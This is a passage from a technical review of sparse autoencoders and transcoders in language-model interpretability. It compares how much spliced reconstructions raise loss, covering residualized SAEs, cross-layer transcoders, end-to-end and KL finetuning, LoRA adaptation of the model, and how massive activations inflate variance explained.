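Here $\Delta_S$ is the loss increase when SAEs replace all the layers in the set $S$ together, and $\Delta_{\{\ell\}}$ is the increase when an SAE replaces layer $\ell$ alone. Suppose replacing layer 6 raises the loss by 0.2 nats and replacing layer 12 raises it by 0.3. If replacing both raises it by 0.8 nats, the overinteraction is 0.8 − (0.2 + 0.3) = +0.3, and the errors make each other worse. If replacing both raises it by only 0.4 nats, the overinteraction is −0.1, and the errors partly overlap.

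Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B with SAE reconstructions. With ordinary SAEs, the overinteraction was strongly negative, especially when few features were active, so replacing all four layers at once did much less harm than expected from the sum of the four separate losses.

When replacing several layers does less damage than the sum of the single-layer damages, the errors may overlap, or the model may already be so badly damaged that it can't get much worse. If one SAE alone reduces a model to guessing from token frequencies, adding three more can't do much further harm. A difference near zero between the joint damage and the sum is useful mainly because it lets a researcher predict the joint damage from single-layer tests, but that damage can still be large.

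### Training each SAE on what its layer adds

Much of what the residual stream holds at a later layer is carried over from earlier ones, and ordinary SAEs at different layers all have to encode this shared part again. Poduval and colleagues designed residualized SAEs, or ReSAEs, to avoid the repetition:

1. Choose a few layers, and fit a matrix $A$ and an offset $\mathbf{c}$ that predict the activation at each chosen layer from the activation at the previous one.
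2. Subtract the prediction from the actual activation.
3. Train the later layer's SAE only on the remainder, which is what the earlier layer does not linearly predict.
4. To reconstruct the later activation, apply $A$ and $\mathbf{c}$ to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the SAE's output.

An example with one number per activation shows how this helps when several SAEs run in sequence. Suppose the earlier activation is 10, the later one is 11, $A$ is 0.9 and $\mathbf{c}$ is zero. The prediction is then 9 and the new part is 2. If the first SAE returns 8 instead of 10, and the model itself follows the linear rule, the later layer receives 0.9 × 8 + 2 = 9.2. An ordinary SAE has to encode 9.2, although the correct value for this text was 11. The ReSAE subtracts 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and encodes the remaining 2, as in training. It then adds 7.2 back and outputs 9.2, so the first SAE's error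 remains but hasn't caused a new one.

Poduval and colleagues tested both kinds of SAE in two ways. In clean-activation replacement, which they call teacher forcing, every SAE receives the activation from an unmodified run. In sequential replacement, each SAE receives the activation that results from the earlier replacements, so errors can build up from one SAE to the next, which can't happen with teacher forcing.

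On Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs explained 78% to 86% of the variance, depending on the number of active features, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. But ReSAEs gave a lower loss than ordinary SAEs in clean-activation replacement at every setting. With 320 active features per layer, the loss with ReSAEs was 2.398 nats, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. Poduval and colleagues conclude that ReSAEs use less of their capacity on variance that has little effect on later layers.

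Part of the ReSAE's advantage may simply come from using more active features. Overwriting the residual stream at every token discards what earlier layers wrote to it, so only the reconstruction at layer 18, the last chosen layer, can affect the output. An ordinary SAE builds that reconstruction from its own 320 active features. A ReSAE also uses what the SAEs at layers 0, 6 and 12 encoded, for a total of about 1,280 active features. The clean-activation result therefore compares reconstructions at only one layer, built from unequal numbers of active features.

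Sequential replacement is closer to what circuit research needs. In Gemma 2 9B, Poduval and colleagues replaced four, five or seven layers between layer 2 and layer 26, with 160 active features per layer. ReSAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 nats, about half the increase of 1.59 to 2.37 nats with ordinary SAEs. In clean-activation replacement, ReSAEs raised it by only 0.03 to 0.06 nats, so most of the increase in sequential replacement comes from accumulated errors. ReSAEs reduce this accumulation but are far from removing it, since even an increase of 0.74 nats roughly halves the average probability of the right token.

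Ordinary SAEs did less damage than ReSAEs to Pythia-1.4B in sequential replacement when few features were active. ReSAEs overtook them only at 160 active features per layer. Ordinary SAEs also scored higher at every setting on spurious correlation removal. This test deletes the features for a misleading attribute, such as gender, and checks whether a classifier of professions stops relying on it. ReSAEs did better at probing with only a few features.

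### Replacing every MLP

Researchers who trace circuits often use transcoders instead of SAEs. An SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, while a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output from a few active features. The transcoder replaces the MLP's computation but leaves the residual stream in place, so information can still bypass it. This makes it feasible to replace every MLP in a model at once.

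Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is the decoder from that layer to layer $\ell$. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. With all the MLPs replaced and attention running as usual, the model's most probable next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. Separate transcoders for each layer did worse.

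How bad 50% is depends on which tokens were tested. Ameisen and colleagues included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The original model therefore scores 100% on these tokens, while the replacement gets half of them wrong. On ordinary text, agreement could be higher, because the filter removes easy tokens, or lower, because it also removes tokens that the original model gets wrong and may be unsure about.

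People still quote about 50% as the agreement for full replacement by cross-layer transcoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, gives this figure. There seems to be no higher published figure for a general language model, and no published figure at all for a large current one.

An image model with all its MLP layers replaced does better, but on an easier task. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), cross-layer transcoders replaced all 12 MLP layers of CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels. On one set of images, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 70.8% when the transcoders replaced the MLP outputs at every token. On another, it fell from 61.7% to 51.1% when they replaced the outputs only at the tokens that represent patches of the image. Replacing the outputs only at the token CLIP uses for its final classification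 barely reduced accuracy, but the original MLPs still processed every patch of the image.

Sparse features may not be the best replacement for an MLP. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, between 32 and 128 per token, and set the others to zero. This worked badly on its own, so they trained a matrix for each layer to correct the output. The corrected model had a lower KL divergence from the original than models with transcoders, although the corrected neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. This held for several models.

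Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as evidence that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter to the model's behaviour. But their correction was partly trained to minimise KL, the measure on which the neurons did better, while transcoders usually learn only from reconstruction error. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same correction.

The weight-splitting method of Bushnaq and colleagues reduced performance much less than splicing in several SAEs does, but their model had only four layers over which errors could build up.

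### Carrying the errors along

Because a full replacement is this inaccurate, most circuit research keeps the error terms, which restore the original output. Marks and colleagues kept these terms for the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output at every layer, turning the model's computation into a graph of SAE features and error nodes. Chen and colleagues point out that keeping the error terms makes the resulting circuits less interpretable.

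Ameisen and colleagues do something similar with transcoders. For each prompt they build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the output of every MLP.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, but keep the recorded attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed.
3. At every token and layer, add the difference between the original MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

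The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model on that prompt. Its features affect each other linearly, up to the threshold at which each feature becomes active, so one can calculate how much each feature contributes to the next. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same construction with a separate transcoder for each layer.

Error nodes influence later features, but nothing in the graph influences them, so a researcher tracing a computation backwards has to stop there. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a model refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show where the refusal features came from.

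Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or the prompt's tokens, not from errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way from the prompt to the output. On one typical prompt, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

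The difference arises because gaps in an explanation compound along a path, as errors do. On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If features supply 80% of the input at each step, about 60% remains traceable after 2.3 steps (0.80 to the power of 2.3). If they supply 78%, about 40% remains traceable after 3.7 steps. These rough estimates are close to the measured replacement scores. They suggest long chains of reasoning will be the hardest to trace, even when each step looks well explained.

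Researchers can also study features without splicing in a reconstruction. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) subtracted one feature's contribution at a time from a chess model's activations and recorded how the move probabilities and later features changed. Everything the features miss stays in the activation, so the model plays normally apart from the deliberate change. This method shows what a feature does, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's play all the features together explain.

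### The same output by a different route

Adding the errors ensures that the local replacement model gives the right output on one prompt, but it may still work differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change to the activations of both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Over the following layers, the direction of the effects gradually became less accurate, and their size could become completely wrong, more so with larger transcoders. The recorded error terms are correct only for the original activations, so they can't compensate once those activations are changed.

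Cross-layer transcoders can also skip intermediate steps that the model performs, because a feature can write to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. There is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. The short paths that give cross-layer transcoders their better replacement score may therefore be partly an artefact.

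Fixed attention patterns leave another gap. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", a model may predict "Sally" by attending to the word after the first "Aunt". A graph with fixed attention shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Lin and colleagues therefore replaced the chess model's attention blocks with sparse features too. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has done the same for Qwen3-1.7B, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users inspect which pairs of features cause attention to move from one token to another. Replacing attention makes more of the computation visible, but it adds a second set of reconstructions at every layer, each with its own errors.

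## Can the damage be reduced, and at what price?

Researchers can often remove a third to a half of the loss increase without using more features per token, by redesigning the SAE, training it on the model's predictions, or adjusting the language model to a finished SAE. The last two methods optimise what the splicing test measures, so a low loss is then weaker evidence that the features match the original model's computation.

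### Separating selection from strength

The original ReLU SAE uses the encoder's offset to determine both whether a feature is active and how strongly, and these two uses can conflict. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature whose encoder reading is high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. A plain ReLU lets the weak positive readings through as false positives. Lowering the offset enough to remove them also lowers every genuine reading by the same amount, so the SAE underestimates the feature's strength.

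JumpReLU avoids the conflict because its learned threshold $\theta$ determines only whether a feature is active. In the worked example at the start, replacing the subtraction with a threshold of 1 would have kept both readings, 5 and 2, and rebuilt the activation exactly. The penalty counts active features instead of adding up their values, so it is the same for an activation of 5 as for one of 0.5 and does not push training to shrink the larger one.

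A count is awkward to train on, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing for a given token. But the average loss over many tokens does change, since a few readings always lie close to the threshold. Its slope for feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}) \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

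where $z_i$ is the encoder's reading for the feature, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of readings at the threshold. The first term in the brackets is the extra error from dropping a borderline activation, and $\lambda$ is the penalty saved by dropping it. If the saving is larger, training raises the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from the readings that fall in a narrow window around $\theta_i$.

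TopK avoids shrinkage more simply, because it needs no penalty. Gao and colleagues tested how much of TopK's advantage comes from avoiding shrinkage. They froze the decoder and the choice of active features, then searched for the activation values that gave the smallest error. In ReLU SAEs, the best values were higher on average than the encoder's, as expected from shrinkage. TopK SAEs showed no such bias. Correcting the values improved the ReLU SAEs' squared error and cross-entropy but closed only part of the gap with TopK, so TopK SAEs must also pick better features or learn better directions.

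On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 features raised the loss by the same amount as TopK SAEs with the same L0, or by slightly less. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this a mild improvement. Five people rated 405 features and found that the two designs' features were similarly interpretable.

Compared with an older design, the Gated SAE, both designs have more features that are active on over 10% of tokens. Such features tend to be harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06% of all features, but a larger share of the features active at any one time. If an SAE had 75 of them, they would supply at least 7.5 of the active features on an average token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that Gated SAEs may be close to the best possible without very frequent features, in which case JumpReLU's better score partly depends on having such features.

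Google's newer SAEs for Gemma 3 are designed to avoid this problem. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, they use JumpReLU with an additional penalty that prevents high-frequency features from forming. They also use a version of the Matryoshka loss, which trains smaller subsets of the features to reconstruct the activation on their own. This is meant to reduce feature absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead.

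### Newer activation functions

The trainable activation function of Yin and colleagues is a ratio of two polynomials, which all features share and which adds only 20 numbers to the SAE. They held L0 near its original value during the further training. To separate the effect of the new function from that of extra training, they repeated the procedure with the function frozen. These are the loss increases in nats for Pythia-160M:

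| Original SAE | L0 | Before | More training, function frozen | More training, function learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 0.404 | 0.358 | 0.187 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.116 |
| TopK | 160 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.105 |

The learned function accounts for 79% of the ReLU SAE's improvement. It started as an ordinary ReLU and developed a smooth jump near zero, much like the one built into JumpReLU. The large gain therefore comes mostly from reproducing a feature of existing designs, and SAEs that already had a threshold had little left to gain. Results for Gemma-2-2B are similar. The improved ReLU SAE reached a loss increase of 0.016 nats with about 1,270 active features, while a JumpReLU SAE had the same loss increase with 712, and the learned function did not lower it further.

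The upgrade takes little compute, between a few minutes and an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Its effect on interpretability is largely unknown. Yin and colleagues checked only that a classifier trained on all the features of a Pythia-160M SAE was as accurate as before.

Another weakness of TopK is that it gives a simple token as many features as a complicated one. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for each input so that the surviving activations add up to 1 and the number of active features varies. In GPT-2 small, their SAEs had a lower reconstruction error than TopK at all four widths. But splicing changed the cross-entropy by 0.01 nats with 12,288 features and by 1.5 nats with half as many, and the TopK SAEs they trained for comparison were similarly erratic. Differences this large between neighbouring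 widths suggest that something other than the design affected the results.

Other redesigns change what the SAE has to reconstruct. ReSAEs leave out the part that can be predicted from an earlier layer, and Delisle and Tan remove a single dominant direction before training.

### Making the SAE larger

More features also reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the share of the variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. With $n$ features, of which $k$ are active, it is

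$$e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The second term does not depend on $n$, so widening the SAE cannot reduce it. For $k = 128$, the formula gives an error of 34% with 131,000 features, 23% with 16 million, and at least 18% at any width. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for convergence grows approximately as $n^{0.65}$, so the larger SAE needs roughly 23 times as many. Larger language models also need wider SAEs to reach the same error.

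The floor is an extrapolation, and an SAE could in principle get below it without being useful. An infinitely wide SAE could have one feature for every possible activation. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active feature, but reveal no structure. Gao and colleagues give this example to show that a better trade-off between error and sparsity is not always an improvement.

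### Training the SAE on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, make the splicing test itself the training objective. At each step they splice in the reconstruction and compare the new predictions $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ with the original ones $\mathbf{y}$. The model stays frozen, and only the SAE changes to reduce

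$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}}, \mathbf{y}) + \phi\, \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

where $\phi$ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. Nothing in this loss requires the reconstruction to resemble the original activation. A second version, end-to-end with downstream reconstruction, also penalises differences in the activations $\mathbf{a}^{(k)}$ at every later layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(k)} - \mathbf{a}^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

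Here the SAE sits at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, and $\beta_l$ sets the weight of the new term. The results for GPT-2 small, with roughly matched L0, were as follows:

| Layer | L0 | Loss increase, ordinary SAE | End-to-end | End-to-end with downstream term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18–19 | 0.101 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 6 | 37–43 | 0.228 | 0.099 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 62–75 | 0.202 | 0.131 | 0.144 |

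At layer 6, for L0 between 50 and 300, both versions increased the loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but training the ordinary SAE on twice the data or giving it two thirds more features did not noticeably help, so the extra computing time does not explain the improvement. But the ordinary SAE was a ReLU one with an L1 penalty, and a TopK or JumpReLU SAE would have been a stronger baseline.

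Braun and colleagues found that the downstream term did not make features less interpretable. They had one language model describe each feature and another predict the feature's activations from the description. SAEs with the downstream term scored the same as ordinary SAEs with similar L0. Among SAEs with similar loss increases, those with the downstream term scored higher at layers 2 and 6 and about the same at layer 10.

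### A short finetune at the end

In practice, end-to-end training requires more additional computation than a factor of 2 to 3.5 suggests. Researchers usually compute a large set of activations once, shuffle them, and use them to train many SAEs. They can also stop the model at the layer they need. End-to-end training allows none of this, because every step runs the whole model on intact passages. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that computing activations for six SAEs at a middle layer could take 48 times as much computation with end-to-end training.

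Karvonen's alternative is to train on squared error as usual and switch to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{KL}}$$

The squared error and the KL can differ in size by a factor of 50 to 1,000. Recalculating $\alpha$ for each batch gives them equal weight and keeps the total at its previous scale, so settings such as the sparsity penalty still work. If the squared error is 200 and the KL is 0.5, then $\alpha$ is 400, each term contributes 100 after halving, and the total remains 200.

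This removed 20% to 50% of the loss increase. On Gemma-2-2B with 40, 80 or 160 active features, it matched or beat training on the combined loss from the start, in about half the time. With only 20 active features, it did worse and had not fully converged. With 160, training on squared error alone worked about as well as using the combined loss from the start, so training on the output seems to matter most when the SAE has few active features.

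A small correction achieves much of the gain. A rank-2 change to the SAE's weights, in which each weight matrix can change in only two independent directions, still produced more than half of the improvement. A small linear correction after the SAE produced about 60% of it. Applying one correction after another added very little, which suggests that they all fix the same simple error. Karvonen doesn't identify that error, and fixing it usually leaves most of the loss increase in place.

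### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues leave the SAE frozen and change the language model. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to finetune a model cheaply. It keeps each weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$\hat{h}(\mathbf{x}) = W_0\,\mathbf{x} + AB\,\mathbf{x}$$

A 2,000 × 8,000 matrix has 16 million entries. With a rank of 64, $A$ has 2,000 × 64 entries and $B$ has 64 × 8,000, or 640,000 in total, 4% as many. Chen and colleagues add such matrices to the attention and MLP blocks and train them, with the SAE in place, to minimise the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. For JumpReLU SAEs they adapt only the layers after the SAE, because changing earlier layers could alter how many features are active. A TopK SAE fixes the number of active features, so they can adapt every layer.

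Training the adapters on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap for Gemma 2 models, leaving loss increases of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The adapters were still improving when training ended, so longer training might close more of the gap. The gains tended to be greatest where the original gap was large, including in larger models.

Adaptation was also faster than end-to-end training. For Gemma-2-2B, an SAE plus adaptation reached a loss of 2.60 nats in 12 hours, compared with 37 hours for end-to-end training. Reaching 2.57 nats also took 12 hours with adaptation, compared with 243 hours for end-to-end training. For Llama-3.2-1B, adaptation was 2 to 10 times faster. End-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss on the Llama model, 2.67 nats, but took 213 hours. Chen and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for end-to-end training, which may have slowed it down.

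The improvement partly carries over to benchmarks. Adaptation recovered between a quarter and just under half of the points lost to splicing on MMLU and HellaSwag. Gemma 2 9B, for example, regained 1.5 of its 5.8 lost points on MMLU. The changes on TruthfulQA were within noise.

The adapters helped much more when the model ran with several SAEs at once. Chen and colleagues trained the adapters with all the SAEs in place, and the loss of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 3.55 to 2.45 nats with three SAEs and from 7.83 to 2.78 nats with seven. If the unmodified model's loss is about 2 nats, the seven SAEs still cut the average probability of the right token by more than half. But the adapters improved the model from almost useless to mediocre, which could make it possible to trace circuits without error terms. They have not shown that circuits found this way are more faithful.

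Adapting only the layer directly after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers. Adapting a single layer farther from the SAE helped less. The improvement consists mostly of small gains on many tokens, and the loss increased on 37% of tokens.

### Does a low loss still count as evidence?

Braun and colleagues argue that a good explanation of a model should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. They are answering an objection they raise themselves, based on Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

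This is a good defence of the goal, but once an SAE has learned from the model's predictions, they are no longer an independent check on it. A low loss then mainly shows that training worked. Testing on new text rules out memorisation, but it can't show that the features are the ones the model uses.

Karvonen's results show that this is a practical problem. SAEs trained on the combined loss from the start had similar cross-entropy to SAEs that got only the short finetune, but scored notably lower on several SAEBench tests. One test deletes the features for a concept and checks whether a classifier for that concept gets worse, as it should if the features isolate the concept. Another, RAVEL, checks whether one can change a single fact in the model, such as the country a city is in, without also changing the language spoken there.

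The cause is uncertain. The end-to-end SAEs were trained on unshuffled text, where neighbouring activations resemble each other, and this may have harmed their features. Larger batches should reduce such an effect, but they made little difference when Karvonen tried them in finetuning. Alternatively, end-to-end SAEs may be more faithful to the model, whose real features may be less tidy than the concepts SAEBench tests.

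After the short finetune, ReLU SAEs improved on RAVEL and on tests of whether single features track known concepts, but became worse at removing spurious correlations. TopK SAEs changed less, and on some measures they changed in the opposite direction. These results don't contradict Braun and colleagues' finding about interpretability, since a feature can be easy to describe without isolating a concept that a researcher wants to remove.

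### The same predictions by another route

An SAE trained only on predictions could arrive at them through a different computation from the original model's. For example, it could learn a direction that a later layer happens to convert into the right output, even though the original model never uses that direction for this purpose. The explanation would describe a shortcut that exists only in the spliced model.

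The plain end-to-end SAEs show signs of this. In GPT-2 small, they left the activations at every later layer much further from the originals than an ordinary SAE did, even when the loss increase was the same. Their features also changed a lot when Braun and colleagues repeated the training from a different random start, which suggests that many different sets of features, at most one of which the model actually uses, can produce the same predictions.

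The downstream term largely removes these signs. With it, the distance from the original activations in later layers was almost the same as for an ordinary SAE, and the features were similar from one random start to the next. At layer 6, an SAE trained with the term did slightly less damage with 37 active features than an ordinary SAE did with 69. It is therefore a better choice than the plain version for studying the model's internal computation. Karvonen's finetune keeps the squared error in its training objective, which provides a similar safeguard. Finetuning on KL alone reached practically the same loss but made the squared error significantly worse.

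Chen and colleagues checked their adapted models in the same way, on 500,000 tokens. With the SAE in place, activations in later layers were slightly closer to the original model's after adaptation than before, and pointed in slightly more similar directions. Adaptation therefore doesn't seem to make the model compute its output in a different way. Still, activations can be close on average and differ in the few directions that matter for a particular behaviour. A stricter check would make the same change to the activations of both models and compare the effects, as Ameisen and colleagues did with transcoders.

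### Is it still the same model?

Researchers usually want to explain a model that people use, and adaptation changes that model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unacceptable for some purposes. They reply that splicing in an SAE already changes the model, and that adaptation brings the spliced model's predictions closer to the original's.

Adapters placed only after a frozen SAE can bring predictions closer to the original model's without making the SAE explain more, because they leave the features, their activations and the reconstruction unchanged. The later layers become better at using the reconstruction, perhaps by correcting a consistent distortion or inferring missing information from the features that are present. For example, if the SAE always drops a feature for French text but keeps several for French words, an adapted layer could learn to infer the language from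 the words. The original model did not need to make this inference, so a circuit that includes it would be partly a product of the adaptation.

Testing the adapted models without the SAE gives some idea of how much the adapters change them. Gemma 2 2B and 27B scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher on MMLU with the adapters than the original models did, and the 9B model scored 1.2 points lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that adaptation does not harm general capabilities, which is roughly right. But even a small improvement means that the adapted model differs from the one the SAE was meant to explain.

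Finetuning the SAE avoids this objection because it doesn't change the model. In Karvonen's comparison on Gemma-2-2B, it also reduced the loss slightly more than adapting every layer, and much more than adapting only the layers after the SAE. But Karvonen tested only one SAE at a time, so it is unknown whether finetuning could match the gains from adaptation when seven SAEs are used together.

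## Does a better score mean a better autoencoder?

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how much variance it explains and how little its reconstructions raise the language model's loss. Treating these numbers as signs of quality assumes that a small squared error does little harm to the model's performance, and that an SAE that does little harm has found the features the model uses. The first assumption holds only under narrow conditions, and the evidence for the second is weak.

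### From squared error to damage

The best support for the first inference is the power law that Gao and colleagues found between squared error and loss increase, among SAEs of different sizes with the same L0. With such a law, one could calculate the loss increase from the squared error without running the language model.

However, the law differs from one SAE design to another. In GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs raised the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions at the same squared error. The law can also fail within a single design, for example when someone changes K, the number of active features, after training. When only the size increases, the errors presumably shrink but stay similar in kind. Changing anything else can alter which parts of the activation the SAE gets wrong, and those parts may matter more or less to later layers. For instance, ReSAEs explained less variance than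 ordinary SAEs but gave a lower loss.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

A more basic problem is that a few extreme tokens can determine most of the variance explained. Many language models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often including the first token of the text. These tokens attract attention from other tokens and seem to serve as a default target for attention heads. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations can concentrate most of the variance in a model's middle layers in a single direction, from 69% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

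This inflates the variance explained by an amount that is easy to derive. Let $w$ be the dominant direction's share of the variance, $U_1$ the unexplained share of the variance along that direction, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ the unexplained share of the variance in all other directions. The total unexplained share is a weighted average:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_1 + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, it accounted for less than 0.3% of the squared error. The first term is then negligible, which leaves

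$$\frac{U_{\text{rest}}}{U_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

Delisle and Tan call this ratio the dominance factor, and the approximation matched their measurements to within 0.2%. The factor is about 32 in GPT-2 small, where $w$ is 96.85%, and about 890 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Their SAE for Qwen explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A reconstruction that kept only each token's position along that direction, and replaced everything else with the average, would explain 99.89% of the total variance.

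The table gives their results for TopK SAEs with 64 active features, trained at the middle layer of nine models. The last two columns give the loss increase in nats for ordinary SAEs and for SAEs trained with the dominant direction removed.

| Model | Variance in dominant direction | Unexplained, all directions | Unexplained, other directions | Loss increase, ordinary | Loss increase, direction removed |
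|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
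| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Variance explained doesn't predict which model's loss increases most here. The SAE for Gemma-2-9B leaves the most variance unexplained but causes the smallest loss increase. Correcting for the dominant direction doesn't help much, since the SAE for Pythia-70M has the smallest error in the other directions but causes the second-largest loss increase. Across the nine models, the rank correlation with the loss increase is −0.08 for the total unexplained variance and 0.15 for the corrected version. Some of this is expected, because models differ in how sensitive they are to errors.

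The inflation also varies between layers of the same model. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction accounts for 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer. A plot of variance explained against layer could therefore decline towards the output even if the SAEs were equally good at every layer.

### Removing the dominant direction

To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction before splicing. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the unexplained variance in the other directions by 34% and the increase in loss by 44%. The total variance explained rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%, so the improvement would barely have shown in the usual score. In the other eight models, the increase in loss fell by between 1% and 11%.

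The gain probably comes from freeing up active features. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in the ordinary SAEs for GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen pointed partly along the dominant direction, leaving almost none to describe the rest of the activation. Even on ordinary tokens, about 27 did in Qwen, compared with three or fewer in the other two models, which may be why Qwen gained so much.

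The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the restored component is an extra number that the SAE doesn't have to encode. When Delisle and Tan compensated by allowing only 63 active features, the method kept 99% of its improvement in reconstruction for Qwen and 68% to 80% for three other models. The loss increases come from only one SAE per model. The features also no longer account for the restored component, so an explanation built from them leaves out something the model uses to direct attention.

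Whitening, another method, rescales the activations before training so that all directions vary by similar amounts. In Qwen, it reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39% but raised the total squared error to 2.4 times that of the ordinary SAE. A researcher who looked only at variance explained would have missed the improvement and rejected the method.

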